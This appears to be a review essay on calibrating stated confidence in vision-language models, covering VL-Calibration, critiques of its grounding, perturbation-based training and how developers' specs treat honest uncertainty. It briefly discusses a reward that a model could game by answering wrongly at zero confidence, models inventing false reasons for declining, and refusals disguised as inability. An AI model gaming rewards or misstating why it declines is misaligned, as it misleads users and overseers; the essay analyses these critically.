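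reward = right − 2 × (overall − right)² − 0.4 × (visual − target)²

Here "right" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the visual target is 0.67, and the model states a visual confidence of 0.8 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9, which gives an overall confidence of 0.85. A right answer then scores about 0.95. A wrong answer with the same confidences scores about −1.44, nearly all of it due to overconfidence.

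The first two terms come from RLCR, a method for text-only models that Damani, Puri and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). RLCR gives both terms a weight of 1. A model with a probability p of being right then maximizes its expected reward by stating p. That expected reward is p², so choosing the likelier answer always increases it. Damani and colleagues point out that some other ways of scoring confidence, such as a logarithmic penalty, remove the incentive to be right.

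Doubling the weight of the calibration term also weakens that incentive. Without the visual term, the expected reward is p × (2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. If the model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right, an honest reply scores −0.08 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero scores 0. The models don't seem to have exploited this, since their accuracy rose even on benchmarks where they get fewer than half the questions right.

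Xiao and colleagues make one further change, which they call token-level advantage reweighting. Reinforcement learning normally penalises every token of a below-average reply equally. They multiply the penalty on each token of the description by

1 + 0.1 × (1 − 2 × certainty)

where certainty is the visual certainty of that token on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty is 10% larger for a token with a certainty of 0 and 10% smaller for a token with a certainty of 1. The aim is to discourage details that the model made up without looking. But the least certain tokens include connecting words such as "while" and "indicating" as well as visual details, so some of the extra penalty falls on grammar.

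### Better calibration, mostly on mathematics

The table gives averages over 13 benchmarks, about half of which consist of mathematics problems with diagrams. The strongest earlier method was RLCR, which Xiao and colleagues applied to the same models.

| Model and training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, before training | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, strongest earlier method | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
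| Qwen3-VL-4B, VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 61.0% | 0.553 | 0.401 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, strongest earlier method | 73.1% | 0.670 | 0.171 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.764 | 0.071 |

The fall in ECE from 0.421 to 0.098 overstates what the method adds. Accuracy also rose by 21 points, which by itself lowers an overconfident model's ECE. Some of the starting figures also look wrong. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so the ECE of a model that is overconfident throughout can't exceed its error rate. On Geo3K, a set of geometry problems, the 4B model got 48.6% of answers wrong before training, but its reported ECE is 0.773, possibly because the researchers counted unreadable confidences as zero.

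The comparison with RLCR is more reliable. ECE fell from 0.167 to 0.098, and the 2.3-point rise in accuracy would account for only about a third of that improvement. The differences persisted across five runs with different random seeds.

Calibration gains are smallest on questions that need outside knowledge, like the one about the moth. On A-OKVQA, a benchmark of such questions, training lowered the 4B model's ECE from 0.022 to 0.017 and raised the 8B model's from 0.057 to 0.059. Xiao and colleagues report a fall from 0.112 to 0.017, but 0.112 is the ECE after RLCR, which had made calibration worse on this benchmark. Training did improve how well the 4B model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, raising AUROC from 0.584 to 0.695.

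In another test, the researchers removed the pictures from DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems, and asked the questions anyway.

| Qwen3-VL-4B | Average confidence, with pictures | Without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.926 | 0.698 |
| RLCR | 0.937 | 0.532 |
| VL-Calibration | 0.834 | 0.218 |

This result is better than it may look, because VL-Calibration uses the masked pictures only to compute the target and never has the model write a reply without a picture. By contrast, the training in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* needed blank pictures to stop models from answering questions about them.

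### Which parts of the training matter

Xiao and colleagues added the parts of the method to RLCR one at a time and measured the results for the 4B model.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, one confidence | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two confidences, no visual target | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Visual target from entropy alone | 68.8% | 0.723 | 0.119 |
| Visual target from masking alone | 70.9% | 0.721 | 0.124 |
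| Visual target from both | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Both, plus token reweighting | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Asking the model for separate visual and reasoning confidence scores doesn't help by itself. Without a separate target, any pair of scores with the right harmonic mean satisfies the reward, so nothing in the reward ties the visual score to what the model sees. Using both entropy and masking, instead of just one, improves AUROC but not ECE. It also keeps training stable, whereas the model's output became increasingly predictable with entropy alone and increasingly random with masking alone.

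Calibration depended heavily on how much of the picture the researchers masked. ECE was 0.188 with 20% masked, 0.151 with 50%, 0.098 with 80% and 0.142 with 100%. With light masking, the model can still see enough to write the same description, so the comparison provides little information. Blurring the whole picture worked almost as well as masking 80% of it, with an ECE of 0.105.

### Harmonic mean or product

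For a visual confidence of 0.3 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9, the harmonic mean is 0.45 and the product is 0.27. The product is the correct combination if the answer can be right only when both the description and the reasoning are right. If the model has a 30% chance of reading the moth's markings correctly and a 90% chance of reasoning correctly from the right markings, it does both 27% of the time. The two stages don't have to be independent, as long as the reasoning confidence is the chance of sound reasoning given a correct description.

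The harmonic mean can't be right in such a case. Two things can't both succeed more often than the less likely one does, so the overall confidence should be at most 0.3, but the harmonic mean of two different positive numbers is always above the smaller one.

A model sometimes reaches the right answer from a wrong description, though. If it misreads the picture and then picks one of four options at random, it will be right a quarter of the time. The overall chance is then 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.445, which is almost exactly the harmonic mean, but only by coincidence. With two confidences of 0.9, the same calculation gives 0.835, while the harmonic mean is 0.9.

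Xiao and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because it stays low when either number is low and gives a training signal to both, whereas the minimum gives no signal to the larger one. On the 4B model, ECE was 0.098 with the harmonic mean, 0.107 with the geometric mean, 0.121 with the minimum and 0.145 with the ordinary average. They didn't test the product. The choice of formula matters less in training than it would for a user, because the reward pushes the combined number towards the model's accuracy and the two separate numbers shift to fit the formula.

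If both confidences were probabilities, multiplying them would be the better rule for a person who reads them separately. But the visual confidence isn't quite a probability, because its target is relative to the other descriptions in the batch and averages about 0.5 whether the model describes most of the pictures correctly or hardly any. A visual confidence of 0.5 also limits the overall confidence to 0.67, even when the reasoning confidence is 1. On easy questions, the calibration reward therefore pushes the visual confidence above its target, and the model learns to state a number between the target and the value that the calibration reward favors.

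### Missing facts and confident mistakes

VL-Calibration doesn't have the model report a separate confidence for knowledge. The instructions divide the model's thinking into "visual perception analysis" and "logical deduction", which suits a geometry problem that supplies every fact needed to solve it. But if the model recognises a pale tussock moth and doesn't know its range, it can only show this by lowering its reasoning confidence, even though its reasoning is sound. A user who sees a low reasoning confidence therefore can't tell whether to check the argument or look up a fact.

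An unfamiliar species could affect either confidence score. If the model tries to name the moth in its description, its uncertainty about the name raises the description's entropy and lowers the visual target, even when the photograph is sharp. If it describes only the wings and names the moth later, the same gap in its knowledge would affect the reasoning confidence instead.

The second limit is that the visual target measures certainty, not correctness. If a model always mistakes a pale tussock for another grey moth, its description depends strongly on the photograph and contains no hesitation, so the target is high and training rewards the model for being confident. When Xiao and colleagues examined wrong answers with an overall confidence above 0.40, the most common cause was the model confidently describing something that wasn't there or misreading what was there.

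The visual confidence still carries some information about correctness. In 1,000 replies that the researchers labelled by hand, the trained model stated clearly lower visual confidence when it had misread the picture, whereas the original model was highly confident either way. Visual and reasoning confidence also often differ. Among replies with a visual confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, reasoning confidence ranged from 0.1 to 1. The researchers did not test whether the stage with the lower confidence is the one that failed, which a user would need to know to choose between taking a new photograph and consulting a reference book.

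### Changing the text that the confidence should describe

A model could get a low ECE by stating roughly how often it gets each kind of question right, without checking its own work. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, September 2026) argues that stated confidence mostly behaves this way, and that VL-Calibration makes the problem worse. The study tests whether the confidence changes when the text before it changes.

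They replaced one part of a finished reply with an alternative from another model, kept the rest, and had the original model state its confidence again. They then measured how much its probabilities for the scores from 0 to 10 had changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and at most 1. A divergence of 0.1 or less counts as no real change. For instance, if the model gives a 60% probability to 9 and 40% to 8, and the replacement reverses the two, the divergence is only about 0.03.

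The table shows how often the confidence stayed the same for the 4B model, as a range over four sets of mathematics problems.

| Part replaced | Before VL-Calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visual description | About 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Training had much less effect on the 8B model. Before training, 64–73% of the changes to the description left the confidence the same, compared with 70–79% afterwards.

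Yang and colleagues also looked for expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me recheck". These appeared in 22.5% of the original 4B model's replies and 57.2% of the trained model's. They cut each reply off just before the doubt and again after the sentence that followed it, and measured the model's confidence in the same final answer at both points. Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the trained one, and it didn't tend to fall in either model. In one example, the original model expressed doubt six times, reached a wrong answer and stated its confidence as 9 out of 10.

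Expressing doubt doesn't always justify lower confidence. When a model writes "wait" and then corrects a mistake, higher confidence can be justified. The fact that confidence didn't fall on average is therefore weaker evidence than the example suggests. The trained model's confidence also responded to the text more often than the original model's did on this test, which doesn't fit the claim that training stops confidence from depending on the text.

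### The Trajectory-Grounding Score

Yang and colleagues propose two versions of a Trajectory-Grounding Score (TGS), which measures the connection between a model's confidence and its trajectory, meaning everything it writes before giving that confidence. Both versions use the model's average confidence, calculated by weighting each score from 0 to 10 by the probability the model assigns to it.

TGS-self = confidence with its own reasoning visible − confidence with the reasoning hidden

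TGS-pair = confidence after a correct trajectory − confidence after a flawed one

TGS-self compares the model's confidence with and without attention to its description and reasoning. The question, picture and answer stay visible in both cases. If the confidence is 0.85 with the description and reasoning and 0.80 without them, the score is 0.05.

TGS-pair uses a benchmark of about 18,300 examples. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, given the right answer, wrote a correct description and chain of reasoning for each. The researchers made each flawed version by adding one false detail to the description, adding one error to the reasoning without changing the answer, or changing only the answer. TGS-pair is the average over these three kinds of flaw.

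| Model | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, before training | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, VL-Calibration | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VL-Calibration | −0.018 | 0.065 |

After training, hiding the reasoning slightly raised the average confidence, an effect Yang and colleagues call anti-grounding. For the 4B model, the score's 95% interval runs from −0.037 to 0.013, so the score isn't clearly below zero. The fall in the model's TGS-pair is also within the margin of error.

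TGS-self averages rises and falls in confidence, so a score near zero doesn't show that the confidence ignores the reasoning. Suppose that seeing its reasoning raises a model's confidence by 0.2 on the half of the questions it gets right and lowers it by 0.2 on the rest. Its TGS-self would be zero, even though the reasoning moved its confidence in the right direction every time. A negative score could even be a good sign on hard questions, where an accurate assessment of the reasoning should reduce confidence. The 4B model's most negative score, −0.081, is on MathVision, a set of competition problems of which it gets only 48% right. Reporting TGS-self separately for right and wrong answers would show whether the model's confidence uses the reasoning badly or not at all.

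### Drawing confidence from the picture

One possible reply to Yang and colleagues is that the picture stays visible in all of these tests, so a model can use the photograph to check whether it has seen a moth correctly. The photograph is a better source for this than the model's own description. If the model's confidence came directly from the photograph, changing the description would not affect that confidence, and this would not be a fault.

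The reply works well against the evidence from swapped descriptions. Yang and colleagues asked for alternative descriptions that kept the same answer and differed in wording "while remaining consistent with the image". Two accurate descriptions of the same moth should produce the same confidence, so the jump from about 40% to 82–90% could mean that training taught the model to ignore irrelevant differences in wording. The scoring method may also have enlarged the jump, because the original model states one confidence, while the trained model states two and the researchers average the changes in them. If a new description changed the visual confidence but not the reasoning confidence, the average change could still fall below the threshold.

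It works less well against TGS-pair, where the false detail contradicts the picture, so a model that used the picture should detect it. For the trained model, Yang and colleagues measured the visual confidence after the flawed description, which should fall. Yet the description produced the smallest drop of the three parts, so the visual confidence must have fallen by less than 0.053 on average in the 4B model and less than 0.065 in the 8B model. Some of the planted errors may be hard to spot, since they change only 1.6% of the words in a typical description. Given two descriptions, another 8B model identified the one with the error 75.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, a drop of about half a point out of ten is very small for a description that is now false.

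Work on text-only models suggests that stated confidence may depend on neither the picture nor the description. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small group of components that respond to the model's answer, largely regardless of whether it is correct. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that models compute their confidence while writing an answer, store it next to the answer and retrieve it later. That would explain why the text in between has little influence, but not why confidence stays high when the text is wrong.

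A direct test would keep the model's description the same and change only the picture. If the model's visual confidence fell when a blurred photograph of a moth replaced a sharp one, that confidence would depend on the picture. The DynaMath test doesn't show this, because removing the picture also changed what the model wrote.

Yang and colleagues' results on GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, give a more practical reason for caution. VL-Calibration lowered the 8B model's ECE from 0.338 to 0.246 but raised the 4B model's from 0.200 to 0.223. AUROC fell by about 0.01 in both models, and TGS-pair fell from 0.107 to 0.050 in the 4B model and from 0.145 to 0.011 in the 8B model. The training data mainly covered school and university subjects, and the method's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones doesn't seem to carry over to ordinary photographs.

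### Training on clean and damaged copies of a picture

Another way to make confidence depend on the picture is to train the model on a clean and a damaged copy of the same picture and reward it for being less confident about the damaged one. Three methods do this, all with a single confidence rather than separate ones for vision and reasoning.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, train the internal confidence, which they compute from token probabilities over the whole reply. They took 1,936 questions and added noise to the parts of each picture that an image encoder pays most attention to. Besides a reward for right answers, the model earns

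a × tanh(b × drop) ± confidence

where the drop is the confidence with the clean picture minus the confidence with the noisy one, and a and b are constants. The tanh function levels off, so very large drops earn little extra. The last term adds the confidence if the answer to the clean picture is right and subtracts it if it is wrong.

The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, tested on competition mathematics. The changes in confidence are on a logarithmic scale, not in percentage points.

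| Picture | Change in confidence, before | After | ECE, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.646 | 0.622 |
| Noise | −0.32 | −1.39 | 0.662 | 0.638 |
| Hidden areas | −0.24 | −1.13 | 0.662 | 0.651 |
| Different viewpoint | +0.09 | −1.29 | 0.650 | 0.642 |
| Mosaic | +0.11 | −0.86 | 0.654 | 0.631 |

The confidence became much more sensitive to damage, including kinds that weren't in the training, but calibration hardly improved. This may be partly because the last term of the reward favours full confidence in any answer that is more likely to be right than wrong. The confidence-weighted accuracy that Chandu and colleagues proposed does the same.

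Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, train the stated confidence instead, and they avoid setting a target for it. One loss compares right and wrong replies to the same question and applies unless the right reply has a confidence at least 0.05 higher:

ranking loss = max(0, 0.05 − (confidence when right − confidence when wrong))

If a right reply states 0.80 and a wrong one 0.78, the loss is 0.03. The second loss compares replies to the clean and the damaged picture, and demands a larger drop in confidence for heavier damage:

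damage loss = max(0, confidence when damaged − confidence when clean + margin)

The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average results on six sets of multiple-choice questions, with clean pictures and with pictures severely damaged by effects such as noise, fog or compression.

| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, damaged | ECE, clean | ECE, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 61.8% | 0.323 | 0.340 |
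| Damage loss added | 62.3% | 61.2% | 0.299 | 0.314 |
| Ranking loss added | 66.0% | 64.8% | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| Both added | 64.3% | 62.4% | 0.270 | 0.294 |

The ranking loss raised accuracy, the damage loss improved calibration, and using both gave the lowest ECE. But the severe image damage lowered the models' accuracy by only one or two points. Like the fog in ImageNet-C, it was too mild to show whether confidence falls when a picture becomes useless.

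The training also doesn't seem to have achieved its stated aim of making the model less confident about damaged pictures. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE, which after training with both losses comes to 91% for clean pictures and 92% for damaged ones. The lower ECE would then come from lower confidence in general. The aim itself may be wrong here, since a model that answers almost as well from damaged pictures has little reason to be less confident about them. Training on heavier damage made calibration worse.

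Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, damage only the object that the question is about. Automatic tools find the object and trace its outline, and the researchers add noise inside the outline in a number of steps that depends on the confidence they want the model to state:

steps = maximum × (1 − confidence / 100)

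The moth stays sharp for a confidence of 100%, gets a fifth of the maximum noise for 80%, and gets all of it for 0%. The twig behind it always stays clear. The model first learns to state the assigned number. Preference optimisation then trains it to favour that number over its opposite, such as 80% over 20%. The two numbers are the same at 50%, so this second stage teaches nothing about the middle of the scale.

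An object with a fifth of the maximum noise gets a confidence label of 80%, but nobody checked whether models are right 80% of the time at that noise level. The label measures how much noise the researchers added, and a large moth might remain obvious at a level that hides a small one. This may be why calibration stayed poor in some models. On the hardest part of POPE, which tests whether models can tell if an object is in the picture, expected calibration error fell from 0.477 to 0.395 for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 0.185 to 0.129 for InternVL2-8B.

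Calibration didn't improve when Zhao and colleagues spread the noise over the whole picture instead of placing it on the object. One explanation is that noise everywhere teaches a model to react to noisy pictures, while noise on the object teaches it to check whether it can see the object. Their tests used ordinary pictures and so don't show whether the trained models would lower their confidence for a moth that is dark, blurred or half hidden by a leaf.

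## What an honest report of uncertainty should say

Training can make a model state lower confidence about a damaged picture, but someone first has to decide what an honest report should contain. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document describing how their models should behave, and both companies treat expressing uncertainty as part of honesty.

### What the developers ask for

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One value is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model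 Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the October text similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells the model to be forthright about its "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions". The model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should change what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake could cause serious harm. It should normally use words such as "I think" and give percentages only on request. Most research on stated confidence therefore tests replies that give percentages, which OpenAI treats as an exception.

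The same version lists five causes of uncertainty: limits of knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear instructions, questions with no definite answer, and predictions. It does not list poor pictures. Its sample phrases for naming a cause include "If my calculations are correct" but nothing like "If I'm seeing this correctly".

OpenAI's examples separate what a model can't see from what it doesn't know. When a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the model should reply that it can't make out the label and ask for the name of the medication. Guessing ibuprofen breaks the rules, and so does replying only "I can't answer that." In another example, the user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin", a code that a short program can compute from any text. The model should reply that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that computes the hash.

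Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview assesses honesty as part of whether the model follows its constitution, which replaced the 2023 version in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). *Honesty & Hallucinations* lists truthfulness, non-deception and calibration among the properties assessed, and describes calibration as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. This is broader than the statistical meaning, under which a model that guesses with 30% confidence and is right 30% of the time is perfectly calibrated.

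The card also tests factual hallucinations, where the model makes up a fact, separately from input hallucinations, where it describes a picture it wasn't given. A blurred photo of a moth falls between the two, because the picture exists and the model may know a lot about the species.

Neither company's general categories therefore match the division between perceptual and knowledge uncertainty. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character, so Anthropic probably leaves more of these cases to the model's judgment. In the 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI also acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow it.

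### Confidence as a witness's report

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* (ICML 2026) argues that calibration is the wrong standard for confidence expressed in words. Calibration suits something like a measurement, such as the probability a model computes for a token. But a model that writes "I'm 95% sure" is giving testimony, and we expect a witness to have reasons and to reconsider when counter-evidence appears. The paper calls the model's report perceptual testimony because the reasons for it should come from what the model saw.

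The paper proposes three norms. The first is defeater-sensitivity. A defeater, in philosophy, is information that removes or weakens the support for a belief. If someone identified a moth as a pale tussock by the dark lines on its wings, learning that the lines are dirt on the lens would be a defeater. The second norm is that a model's confidence should match the reasons it gives, so a model that mentions a leaf over the wings should be less sure than one that reports a clear view. The third, cross-modal coherence, is that what the model writes should fit what it gets from the picture.

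To illustrate the argument, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 image-classification items. They added noise, covered parts of the pictures, challenged the model in text, and applied "empty pressure", which presumably means pushing back without giving a reason. The model gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but under mild damage its stated confidence stayed near the maximum even as the evidence it cited grew weaker. Calibration scores showed that the model was overconfident, but not that its confidence was disconnected from the reasons it gave.

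Thirty items are too few to measure calibration precisely. A model that is right 95% of the time would get four or more of 30 wrong in about 6% of tests. Comparing the model's confidence before and after damage to the same picture takes fewer examples, which is a practical advantage of the testimony approach. However, high confidence despite mild noise isn't always a fault. A witness can mention light rain and still be certain that the car was red. To show that confidence should have fallen, a test also has to show that the damage made mistakes more likely.

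### Whether calibration and testimony conflict

The paper goes too far in calling it a category error to judge testimony by calibration, because a good track record is one of the main reasons to believe any witness. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain is also making a statement to an audience, and people can reasonably check such statements against the weather.

Calibration is also useful because anyone with the correct answers can check it without having to explain why the model wrote what it did. Convincing explanations don't improve a calibration score, which matters because a text-only model in *Mirage* wrote convincing accounts of X-rays it had never received.

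Much of the apparent conflict comes from averaging. Suppose a model identifies 48 of 50 sharp moth photographs and 32 of 50 blurred ones correctly, and always states 80% confidence. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its expected calibration error is zero, even though its confidence doesn't change when a photograph is blurred. When the error is calculated separately for sharp and blurred photographs, it is 16 points in each group. Requiring calibration under every condition therefore covers much of what defeater-sensitivity requires.

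Calibration doesn't show whether a model gives the right reasons for its uncertainty. A model could state 96% confidence for sharp photographs and 64% for blurred ones, be right exactly that often, and still attribute all its uncertainty to poor light instead of blur.

The two standards can disagree about empty pressure. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and users reply "Are you sure?" to 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. After such a reply, the chance that the answer was right is

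0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.40

If users object mostly to wrong answers, a calibrated model would lower its confidence after an objection, for example from 80% to 40%, even if the user gives no argument. Under the testimony norm, a witness shouldn't give way to mere pressure. The two standards largely agree if the user's objection counts as evidence, as it does here. In a test where researchers object to every answer, the objection carries no information, so under both standards the model should keep its confidence the same. A model can't always tell whether it is in such a test or talking to a user whose objection is informative.

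Uncertainty scores can be unreliable for questions about medical images. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) compared eight ways of estimating uncertainty across 12 vision-language models. The estimates were least reliable where the models were least accurate, which is where a clinician most needs a warning. When the researchers hid the correct option in multiple-choice questions, accuracy collapsed but uncertainty barely changed. This fails both standards, because confidence no longer matches accuracy and doesn't respond to a change that should have made the model doubt every option.

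### Lies, miscalibration and invented explanations

A false report about uncertainty can have one of three faults, and each needs different evidence.

| Fault | What doesn't match | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | What the model states and the information it is acting on | The model had the information and misrepresented it on purpose | It recognises the moth but claims that it can't |
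| Miscalibration | Stated confidence and accuracy | The right answers to many questions | It states 90% confidence about moths and is right half the time |
| Invented explanation | The stated reason and the actual cause | The refusal remains after someone removes the supposed cause | It blames blur, but declines again when shown a sharp picture |

Miscalibration is a property of a model's answers as a group. One wrong answer at 90% confidence doesn't establish it, since a calibrated model is wrong on about one in ten answers at that confidence.

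Miscalibration is a safer description than lying for the gap that Ferdous found between Qwen2-VL-2B's stated and internal confidence, because the experiment does not show that the model can use its internal confidence when writing a number. Similarly, a confident answer about a missing chart, which OpenAI describes as deceptive, is a lie only if the model registered that the chart was missing and described it anyway.

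A model can also invent an explanation without intending to mislead. In He and Chen's billboard example, the model gave a false reason when it completed a fixed opening.

A model can also give a reason that accurately describes the picture but doesn't explain its uncertainty. Suppose a photograph of a moth is blurred, but the model couldn't identify the species from a sharp photograph either. Saying "The picture is blurred" would be accurate, but it would mislead a user who took it to mean that a sharper picture would help. A researcher can detect this only by giving the model a sharper picture and asking again.

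### The case for naming the source

A user's next step depends on why the model is uncertain. A user who reads "I can't see this clearly" can take a new photograph, and one who reads "I don't know this fact" can look it up. If the model gives the wrong reason, the user may waste effort on the wrong remedy even though the model was right to decline.

How much a model's reason for refusing helps depends on what the user could have worked out without it. Suppose a refusal is equally likely to come from a poor photograph or a missing fact, and only the matching remedy works. A user with no other information picks the right remedy half the time. If the model's reasons are right 80% of the time, following them raises this to 80%. But a user who can see the blur may already choose correctly 90% of the time, and would do worse by following the model. Giving a reason is therefore most useful to people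 who can't judge the picture themselves, but they are also the least able to notice when the reason is false.

It is sometimes better to address a less likely cause of uncertainty first because doing so is quicker. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a new photograph, which takes 10 seconds, would settle the question, and a 60% chance that only a five-minute search would. Trying the photograph first takes 10 + 0.6 × 300 = 190 seconds on average, while searching first takes 300 + 0.4 × 10 = 304 seconds. A helpful reply would suggest the photograph first and make clear that it may not be enough.

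### The case for a plain "I'm not sure"

When a model gives a reason for declining to answer, it makes a second claim, which it may have no way to check. Several experiments suggest that these claims are often unreliable. When Lim and colleagues steered text-only models into declining questions they could answer, the models made up reasons for declining. Training on MoHoBench made one model decline far more often, but its reasons got worse. The Trajectory-Grounding Score also suggests that a model's confidence can have little to do with the description and reasoning it has just written.

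If a model has no reliable information about why it failed, "I'm not sure" is more honest than a specific reason such as "the hindwing is out of focus", because it claims less. A specific reason sounds as if the model has checked, so users may trust it, and the remedy it suggests, more than they should.

But a plain refusal can also mislead. OpenAI counts it as a lie of omission if a model deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding. If a model has detected heavy glare and can report it, replying only that it isn't sure would leave out useful information.

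The objection applies mainly to one part of a typical explanation. "The photo is too blurred for me to name the moth" combines a claim about the picture with a claim about why the model failed, and it implies that a better photo would help. A sighted user can check the first claim by looking, and can test the suggested remedy by trying it. The claim about the cause is the hardest to verify, and the model can often leave it out:

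"I can't name this moth. Its wing markings look sharp to me, so a field guide may help more than another photo."

This reply gives the user a reason to choose the field guide without making any claim about what happened inside the model. It can still be wrong, since the model may misjudge the sharpness or describe markings that aren't there. But the user can see why the model made the suggestion and correct it.

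An app can also help identify the reason for a failure. It can measure blur, check the image's resolution, or confirm that a file arrived, and give the model the result. A statement based on such a check is much better supported than a model's guess about its own failure.

### A user who cannot check the picture

Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers and so give little guidance for difficult cases. The older pill-bottle example is also easy if the user can see, because the user can read the medication's name off the bottle when the model asks for it.

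A blind user may have sent the photograph because they can't read the label, in which case asking them for the name won't help. OpenAI's example of a printed page with glare has the same problem. In it, the model asks the user to adjust the page or read it aloud. A blind user could only do the first, and "adjust it slightly" doesn't tell them which way to move the page.

A better reply would give directions that the user can follow without seeing the result, such as "The label is turned away to the left. Rotate the bottle a little to the right and hold it farther from the camera." If the model can't determine which movement would help, it should report that instead of requesting one photograph after another. For questions about medicine, it should also suggest someone who can read the label, such as a pharmacist on a video call.

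Describing what is visible, as in the moth reply, is less of a safeguard here because the user can't compare the description with the picture. The model should give a tentative reading only if it makes clear that the reading is tentative. "It looks like ibuprofen" could lead someone to take the wrong pill, and adding "I think" doesn't make the guess easier to check.

### A missing upload and a partial answer

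When an upload fails, a model should report that no picture arrived. "I'm not sure what this is" would be misleading, because it implies that the model saw something. "The picture is too dark" would be worse, because the user might take a new photograph when they only need to resend the old one. OpenAI lists "I can't see what you're showing me" as a bad reply to a page with glare, because the model can see the page and should name the problem. If no image had arrived, that reply would be true, but "I didn't receive an image" would be more useful.

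The argument for withholding unverified reasons is weak when an image is missing, because an app can confirm that the model received none. The only complication is a misleading record, such as when the app lists one attached file but the model receives no picture. An accurate report would then mention both facts.

A partial answer, such as "a moth, species unsure", is honest if the model is confident that it's a moth but has no good candidate for the species. If the model has a leading candidate, it should name that species, as in "This is a moth, possibly a pale tussock." OpenAI advises the model to put a qualifier near the part of the answer it applies to, so that doubt about the species doesn't make "moth" sound uncertain too.

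A model can also give a broad answer to avoid being wrong. "An insect" is almost certainly true of the moth photograph but nearly useless to someone who wants its native range. A reasonable rule is to give the most specific category the model is confident about and then state what that category leaves open. Here, the reply should add that the model can't give a region without knowing the species. OpenAI tells the model to omit uncertain details that aren't essential, but the species is essential to this question, and not mentioning it would hide why the model can't answer.

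### Refusing by policy and claiming inability

Sometimes a model could answer but its developer doesn't allow it to. Many commercial models decline to name people in photographs for privacy reasons. If such a model replies, "I can't tell who this is," it presents a rule as a limit of its sight or knowledge.

A blind person who asks who is in a family photograph may then mistakenly take several more in better light, when no photograph would change the reply. An honest refusal would be "I don't identify people from their faces, but I can describe what they're wearing." This gives the actual reason and offers something the model can do.

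OpenAI's 2025 Spec supports both replies. Its general rule is against misleading users, and it ranks an open refusal above a lie of omission, and both above an outright lie. But as an exception, when a direct answer would reveal information that a higher-level rule protects, the model should answer as if it didn't know the information. OpenAI's concern is that someone could guess repeatedly and treat each refusal as a sign that the guess was right.

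A similar leak could occur with faces. If a model refuses only when it recognises someone, and otherwise says it doesn't know, each refusal reveals that it has recognised the person. The developer can prevent this, without having the model lie, by making it give the same policy refusal for every face. That refusal is true whether or not the model recognised anyone, and it doesn't reveal which. OpenAI uses the same approach in one of its examples, where the model declines to reveal whether its confidential instructions contain a certain word and would have declined whatever they contained.

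In another example, a developer doesn't want users to know that a bot called Fred runs on GPT-4, and instructs the bot to say it doesn't know. OpenAI counts "I'm not sure" as the correct reply, but warns that using a model's output to mislead people may break its usage policies. The warning makes the developer responsible for the deception, but it doesn't help users interpret the reply. If "I'm not sure" sometimes means "I've been told not to tell you", it is weaker evidence of uncertainty everywhere else.

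A benchmark that counts "I can't tell" as perceptual or knowledge uncertainty will misclassify policy refusals worded that way.

### The cost of too much hedging

A model can avoid most confident mistakes by hedging on every answer, but then the hedges stop being useful. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers are wrong. If it hedges on 30 answers, including 16 of the wrong ones, a user who checks those 30 will catch most of the mistakes. If it hedges on all 100, the user has to check everything or ignore the hedges.

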